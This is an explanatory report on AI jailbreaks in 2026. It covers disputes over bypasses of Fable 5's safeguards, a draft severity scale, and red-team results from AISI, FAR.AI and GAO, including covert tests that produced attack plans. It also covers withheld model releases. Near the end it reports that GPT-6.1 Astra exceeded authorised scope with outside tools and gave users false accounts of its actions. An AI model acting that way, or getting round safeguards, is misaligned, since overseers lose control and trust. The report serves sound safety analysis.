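In June the parties disagreed about what Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, and about whether bypassing them mattered if the model produced nothing dangerous.

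The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Fable 5 was supposed to have guardrails that kept people from using it to create cyberattacks, and "that restriction was bypassed within days." His readers took him to be referring to Pliny's claim. On this view, the simplest one, a single forbidden answer counts as a jailbreak, whatever it contains. One reader objected that the result meant little because hardly anyone else has Pliny's skill.

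Anthropic used a far more demanding definition when it denied Pliny's claim. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Sacks thought a way past the safeguards was serious even if the person who found it had done nothing harmful. Moussouris thought Amazon's researchers had not bypassed anything, because fixing code is legitimate work.

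By the end of June, Anthropic was grading jailbreaks by severity, with minor ones ranked below universal and narrow harmful ones. A minor jailbreak gets past the safeguards only for requests in Anthropic's safety margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in this category, though none would have counted as a jailbreak under the definition it had given SecurityWeek earlier that month. The later usage is more helpful because it lets a company admit that someone got past a safeguard and still argue that little harm could follow.

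The disagreement over Amazon's finding is about why Fable 5 refused to review the code but then agreed to fix it, when both tasks involve finding the flaws. If the refusal was correct, the researchers had found a way around the safeguards, but if it was a false alarm, they had only reworded a legitimate request until the model stopped being overcautious. Anthropic's list of what the classifiers should block mostly supports the second explanation, though not for the demonstration exploit. Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use. It lists finding flaws that other tools can find as a low-risk use, which it generally wants to allow but often blocks to be safe.

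Anthropic continued to say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and repeated the claim in the statement announcing the shutdown. It defined a universal jailbreak as a method that can "very broadly bypass" the safeguards and unblock a wide range of hacking abilities. But the government was worried that somebody could get any of Mythos's abilities out of Fable. One narrow jailbreak might be enough for that, and Anthropic had said from the start that narrow ones existed.

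Breadth is also hard to measure. Amazon's technique looks narrow in the kinds of help it produced, which were repairs and tests, but it may look broad in its range of targets, because an attacker can ask for fixes to any program whose code they have. Anthropic's definition doesn't specify how wide a range of abilities a jailbreak must unlock to be universal, and Anthropic itself judged that Pliny's answers, which covered several subjects, were not a jailbreak.

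The claim that no universal jailbreak was found is still useful. A whole cyberattack takes many steps, as making a weapon does, so a broad jailbreak is usually more dangerous than a narrow one. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and counter the jailbreaks that succeed. But officials and customers also needed to know how much damage a given jailbreak could do, which the claim doesn't address.

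### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

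An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The last column of the table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding as an illustration and is not Anthropic's rating.

| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | Zero, if other models really do as well |
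| Breadth | The technique works on more targets, tasks or types of attack | Probably above zero, since it exposed several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models | Unclear, since the request was simple but the researchers added manual steps |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | The maximum, at least once newspapers had printed it |

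Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling AI models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting would score low on ease, but it would score high on capability gain if it gave experts something they could not have produced themselves. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the model's answers. If only three of the hundred flaws it reports are real, an attacker needs expert knowledge to identify those three, so the gain is smaller.

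Under the zero rule, a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other three scores. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0, even though it was easy to learn and exposed more than one flaw. If the comparison is wrong, the other scores count too, and the level could be considerably higher. The rating depends on the point that Anthropic and the government disagreed about, and a company rating its own model has an interest in finding no gain.

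Under the floor rule, assessors may raise the provisional level if they think the scoring understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique had uncovered a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak would take a long time to fix, or if attackers could combine it with others. The first of these reasons addresses a long-standing complaint about counting only universal jailbreaks, since a single result can be severe on its own. It is less clear whether assessors can raise findings that score zero, because the zero rule, read literally, ends the scoring before they can use this discretion.

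Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that the zero rule depends on timing. Two of its three hypothetical cases are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw, and both count as severe. The third is set today, when the capability gain is zero, so the finding is CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in each case, but the tools available to everyone else have changed. The floor therefore holds only for one assessment, and a later assessment of the same jailbreak can be lower.

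### Does severity fall as every model improves?

One objection to this moving baseline is that as models grow more capable, a jailbreak that gives the same help will score lower, even though the help is just as dangerous. Suppose that ordinary tools let criminals carry out 10 serious break-ins a year, and that a jailbroken model would raise this to 50, so the jailbreak adds 40. A few years later, freely available models are good enough for 50 break-ins by themselves. The same jailbreak now adds nothing and scores zero, even though there are five times as many break-ins as before.

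Anthropic would answer that the scale measures added risk, which is the right thing to measure when deciding which jailbreak to fix first. Blocking help that criminals can get elsewhere prevents no break-ins, and it makes the model worse for the people defending against them. The open letter's signatories made a similar case against the order, which left GPT-5.5 on sale. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model in a demonstration that week to "completely ransomware a machine". A jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave only the same help would have added little to what an attacker could already do.

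But the Log4Shell example makes the scale look better than it is. Finding Log4Shell gives attackers no advantage today largely because defenders have had years to repair it and have scanners that look for it, so the danger has gone down. Capability gain can also fall because the baseline rises when several companies' models become able to find flaws that nobody has repaired, and in that case the danger has not gone down. Defenders can use the new models too, which helps, but they still have to install the repairs before attackers strike.

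Comparing each model with its rivals can also leave a shared problem unfixed. Suppose two companies' models both give dangerous help when jailbroken, and nothing else does. If the baseline includes what a jailbroken rival can do, each company can correctly report that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers could use the other model. Yet fixing both models would remove the danger. An assessor can avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with tools that give the same help without a jailbreak, or by assessing all the affected models together. Anthropic's comparison for Amazon's finding avoids the problem if, as Anthropic reported, the other models needed no bypass. Any company would also struggle to remove help that people can get from Kimi K2.7, because Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, releases their weights and users can run their own copies.

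A low CJS level is therefore a reason not to rush out a fix or withdraw one model while others remain available, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe or that the overall danger is acceptable. Officials deciding whether companies should sell models with these abilities at all would have to estimate the total risk, which the scale doesn't measure.

Anthropic soon began to refer to the severity of jailbreaks in its safety claims. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, it reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That is closer to what officials wanted to know in June than a claim about universal jailbreaks. But critical is the highest of the five levels, so the statement doesn't rule out that someone had found a high-severity jailbreak.

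## Have safeguards improved, and is the improvement enough?

Some models have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024, and outside testers have measured the change. But those testers still find universal jailbreaks in well-defended models. The improvement is also limited to certain companies and subjects. Whether it is enough depends on what people expect safeguards to achieve.

### From minutes to hours

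The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes with a method that was already public. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new, more complex attack.

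Once the experts had a jailbreak, the newer model complied with 89% of the harmful requests, compared with 98% for the older one. The safeguards had made the model harder to jailbreak but did little to limit what an attacker could get afterwards. By then AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

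The fortyfold rise is between two unnamed models, so it isn't an industry average. Blocking one well-known attack can raise the time needed to break a model's safeguards from minutes to hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said that his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defences improve. Testers who have had more practice should need less time against the same safeguard, so the ratio may understate the progress. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

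Davies credits the gains to deliberate work by companies. AISI has seen little sign that smarter models simply understand when someone is trying to misuse them, though people thought this was possible when Davies entered the field. In a contest AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker monitoring model cannot follow the conversation.

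The uneven protection supports his view. AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biology and about ten minutes on other subjects, although the model was equally capable in all of them. On biology, one company's recent model took about 30 minutes and another's took about five hours. Companies have put the most work into biology safeguards, and subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block without hindering ordinary users. Even within a single subject, AISI found some malicious requests that a model answered without any jailbreak.

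### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI's 2026 tests of OpenAI's models concerned hacking, where legitimate and malicious requests look much more alike. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

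GPT-5.6 Sol followed that summer. OpenAI disclosed in its system card that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

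These results don't show that progress stopped after 2025, because hacking and biology are different subjects and the testers had unusual help. Unlike a criminal, AISI's testers of GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model and the exact wording of its rules, and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. But the results give no reason to think that the time needed is still rising fortyfold every six months.

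OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time. It tested the best one on a public set of hacking tasks called CyberGym. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI made changes. The 0% result applies only to that attack, and AISI's findings suggest that others remained.

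The card also shows how protection can shift from one layer to another. GPT-5.6 Sol itself responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, down slightly from GPT-5.5's 95.8%, but it avoided over-blocking on 98.9% of harmless ones, up from 91.7%. OpenAI relies on separate monitoring to catch much of what the model lets through. On deliberately difficult examples, this monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk hacking cases.

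### Four companies under the same attacks

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on models from four companies and published the results by name in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

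The group tested attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the group tested in three rounds. To advance, an attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a subject, and then on at least half of another 24. It counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject if it worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests, even if it failed in other subjects.

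Automated judges checked whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details listed in a rubric. The group compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 600 answers. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the reported number.

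The table combines these counts with the cost estimates in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
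| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound based on finding nothing, so the true cost could be far higher. Expert help made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, for example, 77% of the expert-designed attacks were universal in at least one subject, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

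The launch post overstates one result when it says the $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every subject tested. Timm and colleagues counted attacks that were universal in only one subject, and none of the expert-designed attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four subjects, the newer model was at least as easy to break. Like AISI's results, this suggests targeted work on biology rather than a general improvement.

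FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. That largely explains why GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks in July, although AISI had broken it in every round. Together, the tests show that ready-made techniques no longer work on the model, but that skilled people can break it when they have time and inside information.

Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since FAR.AI checked that answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct or would have helped anyone. But all four models faced the same requests, so differences in severity can hardly explain why hundreds of attacks worked on Gemini and none on Claude. Anthropic attributed its result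 to sustained investment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to WIRED.

The result has also encouraged people who had doubted that defences could work. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has studied attacks on machine-learning systems for a decade, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* says he was "fairly bearish" about defences until recently.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks reviewers to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The grades cover much more than safeguards, including how companies assess risk. None of the nine companies scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The French company Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI (the index's name for Grok's maker)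 all failed. xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh.

The grades broadly match the results of FAR.AI's test at the top and the bottom, but Google DeepMind came third in the index with a model that hundreds of attacks could break. A company can assess risks carefully and still leave gaps in its safeguards. A C+ also reflects the reviewers' view of what companies should do, so it doesn't measure how often safeguards fail.

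### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without identifying itself to the companies. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, that all four had produced feasible attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two helped plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid.

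The safeguards reacted in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's testers got around them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. The testers' success is relevant to the argument that suspensions discourage jailbreaks, because losing an account deters an attacker only if opening another is difficult or risky.

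Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that GAO assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random and labelled them A to D in its results. Since no platform faced both scenarios, the test is a poor basis for ranking them. Company officials generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety.

GAO's test was easier for an attacker to pass than FAR.AI's, so their results don't necessarily conflict. GAO needed only one workable plan, whereas FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a subject. GAO also ran its tests in the spring, before Anthropic released Fable 5. Planning a real-world attack draws on ordinary information about places and dates, which is much harder for a classifier to detect than instructions for making a nerve agent.

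### Models that anyone can download

All the models in these comparisons run on their makers' computers, where a company can add classifiers, close accounts and repair weaknesses. An open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to download. Users can cheaply train away the model's refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and the maker can't repair downloaded copies. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and about five hours for a well-defended closed one.

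Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the safeguards built into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, were brittle on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of the model to write most of the harmful requests for its comparison of the four closed models.

In *aiXamine* (2026), two open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored above 99 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, ahead of Claude-4.5 at 98.5, GPT-5 at 90.2 and Gemini 3 at 70.4. Open-weight models can evidently learn to refuse very well, but the test only sent prompts as an ordinary user would. Someone who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak prompt, because they can remove the model's refusals.

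Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, tried to reduce the hacking skills an attacker could access by bypassing a model's safeguards. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot released the weights in November.

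The advantage of filtering training data is that removing the model's refusals does not restore the missing knowledge. An attacker would have to teach it to the model, which takes data and skill. AISI had described early evidence that filtering can keep harmful abilities out of open-weight models while preserving useful ones, but thought it unclear how precisely this works in practice. Hacking may be an especially hard case, because finding flaws in software depends on understanding code, and few people would want a model that didn't understand code.

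Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% was also far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot's filtering lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points, which made it less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but the best hacking ability available in a Kimi model still rose sharply. Before K3.1 Pro's release, a joint assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart had found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking.

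### Enough for what? No universal jailbreak

People who argue about whether safeguards are good enough often apply different standards. The strictest is that nobody can find a universal jailbreak. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed this standard in AISI's testing, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed it in FAR.AI's much easier test. Fable 5 had not failed it outright when it launched, but AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

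Timm and colleagues propose a lower bar, the Minimal Standard, under which a company should block known or easily discovered universal jailbreaks with defences that its competitors already use. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and their predecessors Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test, while the Grok and Gemini models did not. FAR.AI concedes that passing doesn't make a model secure. Still, a company's failure is hard to excuse when its competitors' models have blocked the same attacks.

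Both versions of the standard assume that universal jailbreaks matter much more than narrow ones. OpenAI defends this assumption for hacking much as Anthropic did for weapons. An attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that the attacker's effort would rise exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak. That is true only if a failure can end the attack. An attacker who can keep retrying needs about 100 times as much effort for 100 exchanges as for one. But if each exchange carries a 10% chance of a permanent ban, the chance of finishing all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

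The argument is weaker for an attack that needs only a plan. GAO's testers did not need a method that worked on many different requests, so a company that stopped every universal jailbreak could still fail a test like theirs.

### A cost above the attacker's gain

Economists would ask whether an attack pays. Suppose that an attacker expects a gain G with probability q, spends C on the jailbreak and expects other costs K, including the risk of arrest. A rational attacker goes ahead if

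q·G > C + K.

For most criminals, $58 or $278 is negligible, and even $14,000 might not deter them. A gang with a 5% chance of extorting $1 million has an expected gain of $50,000, so a $14,000 jailbreak is worthwhile if the gang's other costs are below $36,000. Seven hours of expert work at $300 an hour costs $2,100, so a shortage of people with the necessary skill protects the better models much more than the price of their time does.

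An attacker can also share the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by selling it. If finding one costs $14,000 and 100 customers buy it, each needs to pay only $140 to cover the cost. But selling it widely makes the company more likely to notice and block it, so the protection depends partly on how well the company watches for abuse.

Attackers can also choose between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security depends on the least secure models available, because when one model refuses, an attacker will try another. This is true for any task those models can do. If Grok 4.5 can write working malware, making Fable 5 ten times harder to break won't protect the victim. But if only the most capable models can do the task, security depends on their safeguards, and it doesn't matter that Grok is easy to break.

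Comparing cost and gain is least useful for judging safeguards against people who want to kill. They don't measure success in money, and some are willing to go to prison or die. A safeguard will stop them only if getting past it takes more skill or patience than they have.

### No added uplift

A company can also argue that a jailbreak is tolerable if it gives attackers no more help than they could get without the model. By this standard, a model with weak safeguards can be acceptable because it isn't capable enough to help much with anything dangerous.

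*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of the tasks. A trial like this is much better evidence about uplift than an exam, because someone with correct instructions may still contaminate the samples.

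The trial was too small to reliably detect moderate effects. If the novices were split evenly and AI help raised the completion rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would miss the improvement more than half the time. Because it tested novices, it also can't rule out that AI helps trained biologists, who may need help with only one difficult step. Nor can its results be applied to hacking, where a model can write and run the attack itself and the user's skill matters much less.

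The models have also become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 55.5% of the questions correctly on a virology troubleshooting test, on which 36 human experts had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as potentially able to help novices create known biological threats, partly as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies might change its view. The trial is a good reason to doubt that models with high test scores necessarily make amateurs dangerous, but a repeat with 2026 models could produce a different result.

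Safeguards don't reliably reduce uplift once someone has broken them. Jailbreaks had made Claude Opus 4 less competent, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work showing that this effect disappears as models become more capable. OpenAI's almost unchanged CyberGym score is consistent with that finding.

GAO found a different kind of uplift. The chatbots assembled its attack plans in hours instead of weeks or months, although none of the information was new. Saving that time seems dangerous even when no secret knowledge is involved, because a would-be attacker who has to plan for months has more time to make mistakes, attract attention or give up.

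### Fast repair

Ordinary software always has flaws, and users mostly accept this because the makers repair them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. OpenAI's record with GPT-5.6 partly supports this. Four private testing organisations attacked the model for more than a month, and the company says that, before launch, it dealt with everything they found.

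A company can block a reported jailbreak without fixing the weakness behind it. FAR.AI rewrote the public techniques it collected because it expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. The rewritten versions worked hundreds of times on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judged by how quickly they repair weaknesses, the makers of these models did worse than a single missed jailbreak would suggest, because the methods were public and other companies had already found defences.

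Fast repair also helps less when attackers can quickly find new jailbreaks. If a company takes a week to repair each jailbreak and an expert can find another in six hours, the expert has a working one almost all the time. Fast repair mainly stops people who copy others' methods, and they probably far outnumber the experts. To show that its repairs protect against more than copying, a company would have to publish how long they take and whether testers find the model harder to break afterwards.

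### Time to prepare

The UK AI Security Institute asks only that safeguards delay misuse while society prepares for it. It doubts that anyone can ensure that every model with a given ability will have good safeguards, because the cost of building such a model falls quickly. Strong protection on the most capable models can still create what the policy researcher Helen Toner has called an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders see a dangerous ability coming and when attackers can use it cheaply.

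The institute's report cites outside estimates from late 2025 that put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that still holds, even perfect safeguards on closed models would hold back a new ability for less than a year. That is long enough to find and repair many software flaws, especially with the help of the same models, but probably too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine against an engineered disease.

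The buffer is even shorter if one of the leading closed models is easy to break, because attackers then don't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. They can start as soon as the company with the weakest safeguards releases a model good enough for their purpose.

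## Why are companies that hold back a model accused of seeking publicity?

A company that doubts its safeguards can withhold a model or let only a few chosen customers use it. Critics often call the announcement of such a decision advertising, because describing a model as "too dangerous to release" suggests that it is better than anything on sale. OpenAI faced this accusation over GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did over Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI gave a much less flattering reason for cancelling a model in September 2026, and the scientists who commented welcomed the cancellation.

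### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. It released a small version but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, which researchers at the security company Endgame wrote the following week, lists the misuses OpenAI feared: mass-produced fake news, impersonation, and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI also cited its charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would one day lead it to publish less.

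Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping the model, spreading fear and obstructing other scientists. She pointed out that other groups were working on similar models. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called his blog post on the subject "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". The title referred to press coverage such as the Guardian's headline, which described a fake text generator that might be too dangerous to release.

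The complaint about reproducibility was more specific. Without the model, outsiders can't tell whether a team trained it for so long that it memorised passages, then published only its best samples. OpenAI disclosed that its most famous sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, was the best of ten tries. The Endgame researchers thought GPT-2 was probably not overtrained, given the size of its data and the cost of training it, but they considered the call for an open release legitimate.

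They still defended OpenAI. Some of them had written a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with its staff. They thought its decision to hold back GPT-2 "set a precedent and brought the conversation into the public forum". They argued that although governments could rebuild the model anyway, OpenAI shouldn't give it to people who would misuse it but lacked the skill to build it. They added that no patch could protect the people it might fool, as one can protect flawed software. In future, they proposed, authors who think a model is dangerous should submit it to reviewers. The reviewers would check the science and publish a report that includes a way to reduce the danger.

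The same researchers remarked that people in some security circles had discussed the unreleased GPT-2 more than the 2018 report. This supports the critics, since withholding the model clearly brought OpenAI attention. But anyone who sincerely wanted people to think about misuse would also have noticed that withholding the model worked better than writing a report.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had built and released a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI reported in November that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale). Extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which the company thought was too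 little to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

That last finding is some evidence that the warning was hype, though it is often taken as proof. We would also expect it if the delay had helped, or if propagandists had used the model without anyone noticing. The copy from Brown is more informative, because it showed that the method was real and that OpenAI could not keep it scarce for even a year. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in how to publish such work, and such an experiment can be worthwhile even if the first model turns out to be fairly harmless.

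### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, Anthropic warned about hacking. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and restricted the model to selected partners so that they could fix the flaws first. Outsiders could not check most of this at the time, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

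The UK AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, it used 95 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a program to retrieve hidden text. On the hardest of four levels, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The institute also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the attacker starts without a password and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

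These results make it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing, but they don't confirm all of it. The simulated network had no defenders or security monitoring, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The tests support the claim that Mythos Preview could break into a poorly protected network, but they did not test the more striking claim, about how many unknown flaws it could find in real browsers. Software makers can settle that claim as they repair the flaws and say who reported them.

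Anthropic's lead was short. Within about a month, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks and completed the network attack in two of ten attempts. Neither result differs from Mythos Preview's by more than chance could explain. The institute concluded that hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently, so other companies could expect their models to develop it too.

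The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have done without the extra caution, since GPT-5.5 was already on sale in ChatGPT. It added that critics might be right to blame a shortage of computing power for the slow rollout. Unlike a desire for publicity, a shortage would force a company to limit access to its model, and the company would look better citing the safety of the world's software than admitting it had too few chips.

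The Decoder gave no figures for Anthropic's computing capacity, and the timing of the eventual release is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards or more chips. Two months later it released Fable 5 to everyone and credited the safeguards, but it could also have acquired the chips in that time. Records of how much capacity it had in April, and whether it turned away customers it could have served, would be much better evidence.

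The argument from GPT-5.5 is also weak, because a rival's decision to sell a similar model doesn't show that selling it was safe, particularly when the institute found a universal jailbreak for it in only six hours. GPT-5.5's release does show, however, that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders less time than they might have hoped.

Others soon copied the restriction. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. In September OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first, to give them time to deal with vulnerabilities. Astra was OpenAI's first model to cross the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's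 safety rules.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, now behaved the same way, which might mean that Anthropic had been right, or only that its launch had been good advertising. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said at the same time that the model surpassed Anthropic's best and came meaningfully close to "artificial general intelligence", roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas.

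### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than four weeks after that launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the new model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse in two respects.

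The first was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. GPT-6.1 continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. A user who asks an assistant to tidy a shared folder, for example, has not allowed it to log in to a colleague's account. The second was honesty, since the model did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may never learn that the assistant overstepped.

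Both faults were awkward for OpenAI because it had just advertised the predecessor as its "most aligned model". OpenAI's *Safety overview* had also singled out staying within authorised scope as an improvement. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a test OpenAI built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

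Some readers had doubted that evidence before the cancellation. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argued that a model could pass many of OpenAI's published tests while only pretending to be well behaved. The regression in GPT-6.1 doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra did so, but it suggests that a good score for one version doesn't reliably predict a good score for the next.

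The next day the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with comments from scientists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought it "great news" that a company would stop a release when safety test results fell short. He also wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI made the decision. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence beyond those tests.

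Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the news as one small step. He came closest to the old suspicion, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wanted enforceable rules rather than a slowdown as such, and he wanted governments, not companies, to lead in writing them.

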